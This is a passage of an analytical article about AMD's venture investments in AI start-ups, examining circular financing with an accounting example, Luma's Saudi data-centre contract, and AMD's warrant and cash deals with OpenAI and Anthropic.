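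AMD does own part of SpaceX, Blue Origin's main rival. On 30 June 2026 SpaceX was AMD's largest listed holding, at 43% of a portfolio worth $1.3 billion, according to Arkolith's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc*. That is about $560 million, far more than AMD's stake in Absci. AMD had invested in xAI, which SpaceX bought earlier in the year, so many of the shares probably came from that deal.

### What else comes with the money

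AMD offers the companies it funds help getting Instinct GPUs, direct contact with its engineers, introductions to customers, and "prime speaking slots" at its flagship events. AMD had invested in five of the eight companies on the CES stage, so at least some of the invitations may have come through its venture arm. In Rev's transcript, McClain is the only one of the five companies' speakers who mentions the investment.

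All five speakers had a reason to please AMD, which had invested in their companies, and AMD had a reason to make them look good, since publicity could raise the value of its shares in them. Because the stakes were undisclosed, someone in the audience could easily have taken the speakers for independent customers. Their claims could still be true, including Luma's that it ran 60% of its inference on AMD's chips.

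AMD isn't committed exclusively to these companies either. AMD Ventures has also funded Runway, which sells video models much like Luma's; Odyssey, which builds world models; and Genki Robotics, which is developing a humanoid robot. It has more than $2 billion invested in AI across 70 companies, an average of roughly $29 million each. A few large investments probably account for much of the total, so the average is only a rough guide to the unpublished amounts.

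The start-ups also have ties to companies other than AMD. Amazon, which designs its own AI chips as well as renting out other companies', invested in Luma's larger round, according to *HUMIAN leads $900mn series C round for Luma AI* (Gad, 2025). Samsung's venture arm joined Liquid AI's first major round in 2023, according to Latham & Watkins (2023). Liquid could hardly work with AMD alone, because it sells models for phones, cars and laptops, most of which contain other makers' chips.

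A start-up has some protection when rival chip makers both invest in it. If AMD pressed Luma to use a slower or more expensive chip, Luma could turn to Nvidia, which is also an investor and would lose money if Luma did badly. So when a company backed by both chooses AMD's hardware, that is somewhat better evidence of the hardware's quality than the same choice by a company that depends on AMD's money.

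### Where $100 million goes

Critics of the AI boom often worry about circular finance, in which a supplier gives a customer money that comes back as sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $100 million in a start-up, which then spends $60 million of it on the maker's chips, which cost $30 million to make. The table shows the effect on the chip maker's accounts, leaving out taxes and overheads.

| | Investment | Sale of chips | Together |
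|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | $60 million | $60 million |
| Profit | 0 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Shares in the start-up (asset) | +$100 million | 0 | +$100 million |
| Chips in stock (asset) | 0 | −$30 million | −$30 million |
| Cash (asset) | −$100 million | +$60 million | −$40 million |

The chip maker has $40 million less cash than before, but it reports $60 million in revenue and $30 million in profit. The investment doesn't count as an expense, because the company has exchanged cash for shares, which are also an asset. This is legal and follows normal accounting rules. If the chip maker paid more for the shares than they were worth, the rules would require it to subtract the excess from its revenue, but outsiders can rarely tell what a start-up's shares are worth.

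In effect, the chip maker has bought the shares with $40 million in cash plus chips that cost it $30 million. An ordinary investor would have paid the full $100 million. This is one reason chip makers can offer start-ups better terms than other investors can, and why start-ups accept them.

But if the start-up fails, the chip maker has to write off its $100 million stake and loses $70 million on the two deals together. The $60 million stays in its earlier sales figures, where it looked like demand from an ordinary customer.

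One worry is that some sales would not have happened without the seller's own money, so revenue overstates demand. Another is that if investors lost interest in AI, start-ups would buy fewer chips and AMD's shares in them would lose value at the same time. Something similar happened to telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel around 2001. They had lent young phone and internet companies the money to buy their equipment, and when many of those companies went bankrupt, the makers lost both the customers and the loans.

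Real cases are harder to judge than the example because money from different investors goes into the same bank account. If AMD supplied 10% of a funding round and the start-up spent 10% of the round on AMD's chips, nobody could say whose money had paid for them. It's more useful to ask whether the start-up would have bought the chips without AMD's investment. The companies on AMD's stage rarely publish enough to answer that.

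TensorWave is a simpler case, although it wasn't on stage. AMD Ventures has funded this cloud company, which rents out only AMD's Instinct GPUs, so the money it spends on GPUs goes to AMD, directly or through a server maker.

### Luma's Saudi contract

Luma is the clearest example among the eight. In the same week in November 2025 that it announced the $900 million, AMD, Cisco and the Saudi company Humain said they were forming a joint venture to build data centres. Luma had agreed to buy the entire capacity of the first one, 100 megawatts, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). Humain had also led Luma's funding round. The money was to move like this:

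1. Humain, AMD and other investors pay Luma for new shares.
2. Luma pays for computing at the joint venture's data centre.
3. The joint venture buys AMD's MI450-series GPUs, and AMD records a sale.
4. Humain, AMD and Cisco, as the venture's owners, share its profits or losses.

The contract is very large for a company Luma's size. If a Helios rack and its cooling need 200 to 250 kilowatts, 100 megawatts would power 400 to 500 racks. The racks would cost between $2 billion and $2.75 billion at the reported price of $5 million to $5.5 million each.

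Luma wouldn't need that much at once, because it is renting the computers. But at $3 an hour per GPU, running them all year would cost between $760 million and $950 million. The whole $900 million would cover about a year, with little or nothing left for salaries.

So the contract makes sense only if Luma's income grows a great deal or investors keep adding money. If advertising agencies and film studios pay Luma enough to cover the computing, the money comes from outside the circle, and the investment has just let Luma start sooner. If they don't, Luma will need another funding round, and Humain and AMD would have a strong reason to contribute because their data centre would otherwise lose its first customer.

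Humain planned to build the first 100 megawatts in 2026. In August, AMD (2026) announced that MI355X systems were running in Saudi Arabia, but said the joint venture would not begin installing AMD's newer chips until 2027, with the first capacity due in the second half of that year. That phase could reach 250 megawatts, and presumably includes Luma's share. The announcement doesn't mention Luma, so it's unclear whether the contract still stands in its original form.

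Seven weeks after Luma announced the Humain deal, Jain promised a tenfold expansion in 2026. He may well have had that data centre in mind. If so, the delay means most of the growth will come at least a year late.

### Are small stakes harmless?

Defenders of these investments point out that a supplier's stake can be small compared with what the customer spends. If a chip maker invests $5 million in a company that buys $100 million of its chips, the investment can have paid for at most 5% of the purchase, though it may have helped win the order.

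This reasoning applies less well to Absci. At $3 per GPU per hour, AMD's $20 million would rent about 760 GPUs continuously for a year. Absci hasn't published how many it uses, but it would need thousands for AMD's investment to be small compared with its spending. It also gets some of its AMD computing through Oracle's cloud, so AMD receives only the part of that rent that Oracle spends on new AMD chips. AMD has probably gained more from owning Absci shares than from any GPU sales the investment led to. Those shares rose in value by $46 million in the first half of 2026.

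Another defence is that investing early gives AMD engineering feedback. AMD's engineers can find missing or slow kernels by helping to run unusual models like those of Luma and World Labs. A start-up has few engineers to spare and might not bother with a less popular chip unless its maker offered something in return.

AMD can get feedback without investing, though, as it did when its engineers tuned AstraZeneca's models. Owning shares probably matters more when AMD wants to know a start-up's plans years ahead, while it can still change a chip's design. How useful that is depends on whether AMD's engineers change the design in response, and AMD hasn't described a specific feature that came from one of the five.

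### OpenAI gets AMD's shares, Anthropic gets its cash

AMD's largest deals involve much more money. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The last stage requires a share price of $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion and give OpenAI close to 10% of AMD.

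Unlike a venture investment, this deal may give the customer a stake in AMD rather than giving AMD a stake in the customer. The warrants work like a very large discount that depends on how much OpenAI buys and how well AMD's shares do. Under the same assumptions about Helios racks, six gigawatts of hardware would cost between $120 billion and $165 billion. At a share price of $600, AMD's shareholders would be giving OpenAI shares worth more than half the cost of the hardware.

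Such warrants reduce reported revenue. If a company sells chips for $100 million and gives the customer warrants worth $10 million, it normally reports $90 million in sales. But accountants generally value the warrants on the day the company grants them, so the reduction doesn't grow if the share price later triples. The accounting effect of customers' warrants was a main topic of AMD's earnings call in November 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

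The agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is closer to the simple example. AMD said in July 2026 that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which is set to buy up to two gigawatts of MI450-series chips (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AMD Says Will Invest up to $5 Bn in Anthropic*, 2026). Two gigawatts of Helios racks would cost roughly $40 billion to $55 billion. AMD's investment could cover only about a tenth of that, so most of the money would have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

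The argument that AMD's stake is small is much stronger here than for Absci, if Anthropic buys the full amount. But both figures in the agreement are upper limits. If AMD invested all $5 billion and Anthropic bought only a fifth of a gigawatt, the investment would be about as large as the sale.

| Deal | What AMD gives | What the customer may use | Rough cost of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma AI, through Humain's joint venture | An unpublished part of $900 million | 0.1 gigawatts | $2–2.75 billion |
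| Anthropic | Up to $5 billion in cash | Up to 2 gigawatts | $40–55 billion |
| OpenAI | Up to 160 million AMD shares, at one cent each | Up to 6 gigawatts | $120–165 billion |

### What the eight could add to sales

AMD's data-centre business had $8.5 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier and 64% of the company's total, according to Kovar. A customer would need to spend $85 million in a quarter to account for 1% of data-centre revenue.

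Most of the eight probably bring AMD far less than that. If AMD earned $20,000 from the chips in each of Illumina's largest sequencers and Illumina sold 300 a year, AMD's revenue from them would be $6 million a year. A thousand GPUs for AstraZeneca at $30,000 each would bring in a one-time $30 million. Generative Bionics has a prototype and Blue Origin has development computers, so each needs few chips for now.

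Chips for robots and spacecraft come from a different part of AMD, its embedded business, which had revenue of $1.1 billion in the quarter, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). If Generative Bionics eventually built 10,000 robots a year with $2,000 of AMD chips in each, AMD would receive $20 million a year, less than half a percent of the embedded business's annual revenue at the current rate.

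Liquid AI matters to AMD less directly, by giving people a reason to want a PC that can run AI models. AMD's PC chips brought in $2.9 billion in the quarter, so a 1% increase in sales would be worth $29 million. That increase would be hard to trace to Liquid's models, though, because they also run on competitors' chips. World Labs is now an AMD subsidiary, so AMD can no longer count sales to it as revenue.

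If the joint venture bought $2 billion to $2.75 billion of hardware for Luma within a year, that would be 6% to 8% of AMD's data-centre revenue at the third-quarter rate. The share will probably be smaller by the time the racks arrive, since AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, according to 东方财富网. At that point, Anthropic could be buying 20 times as much capacity as Luma, and OpenAI 60 times as much.
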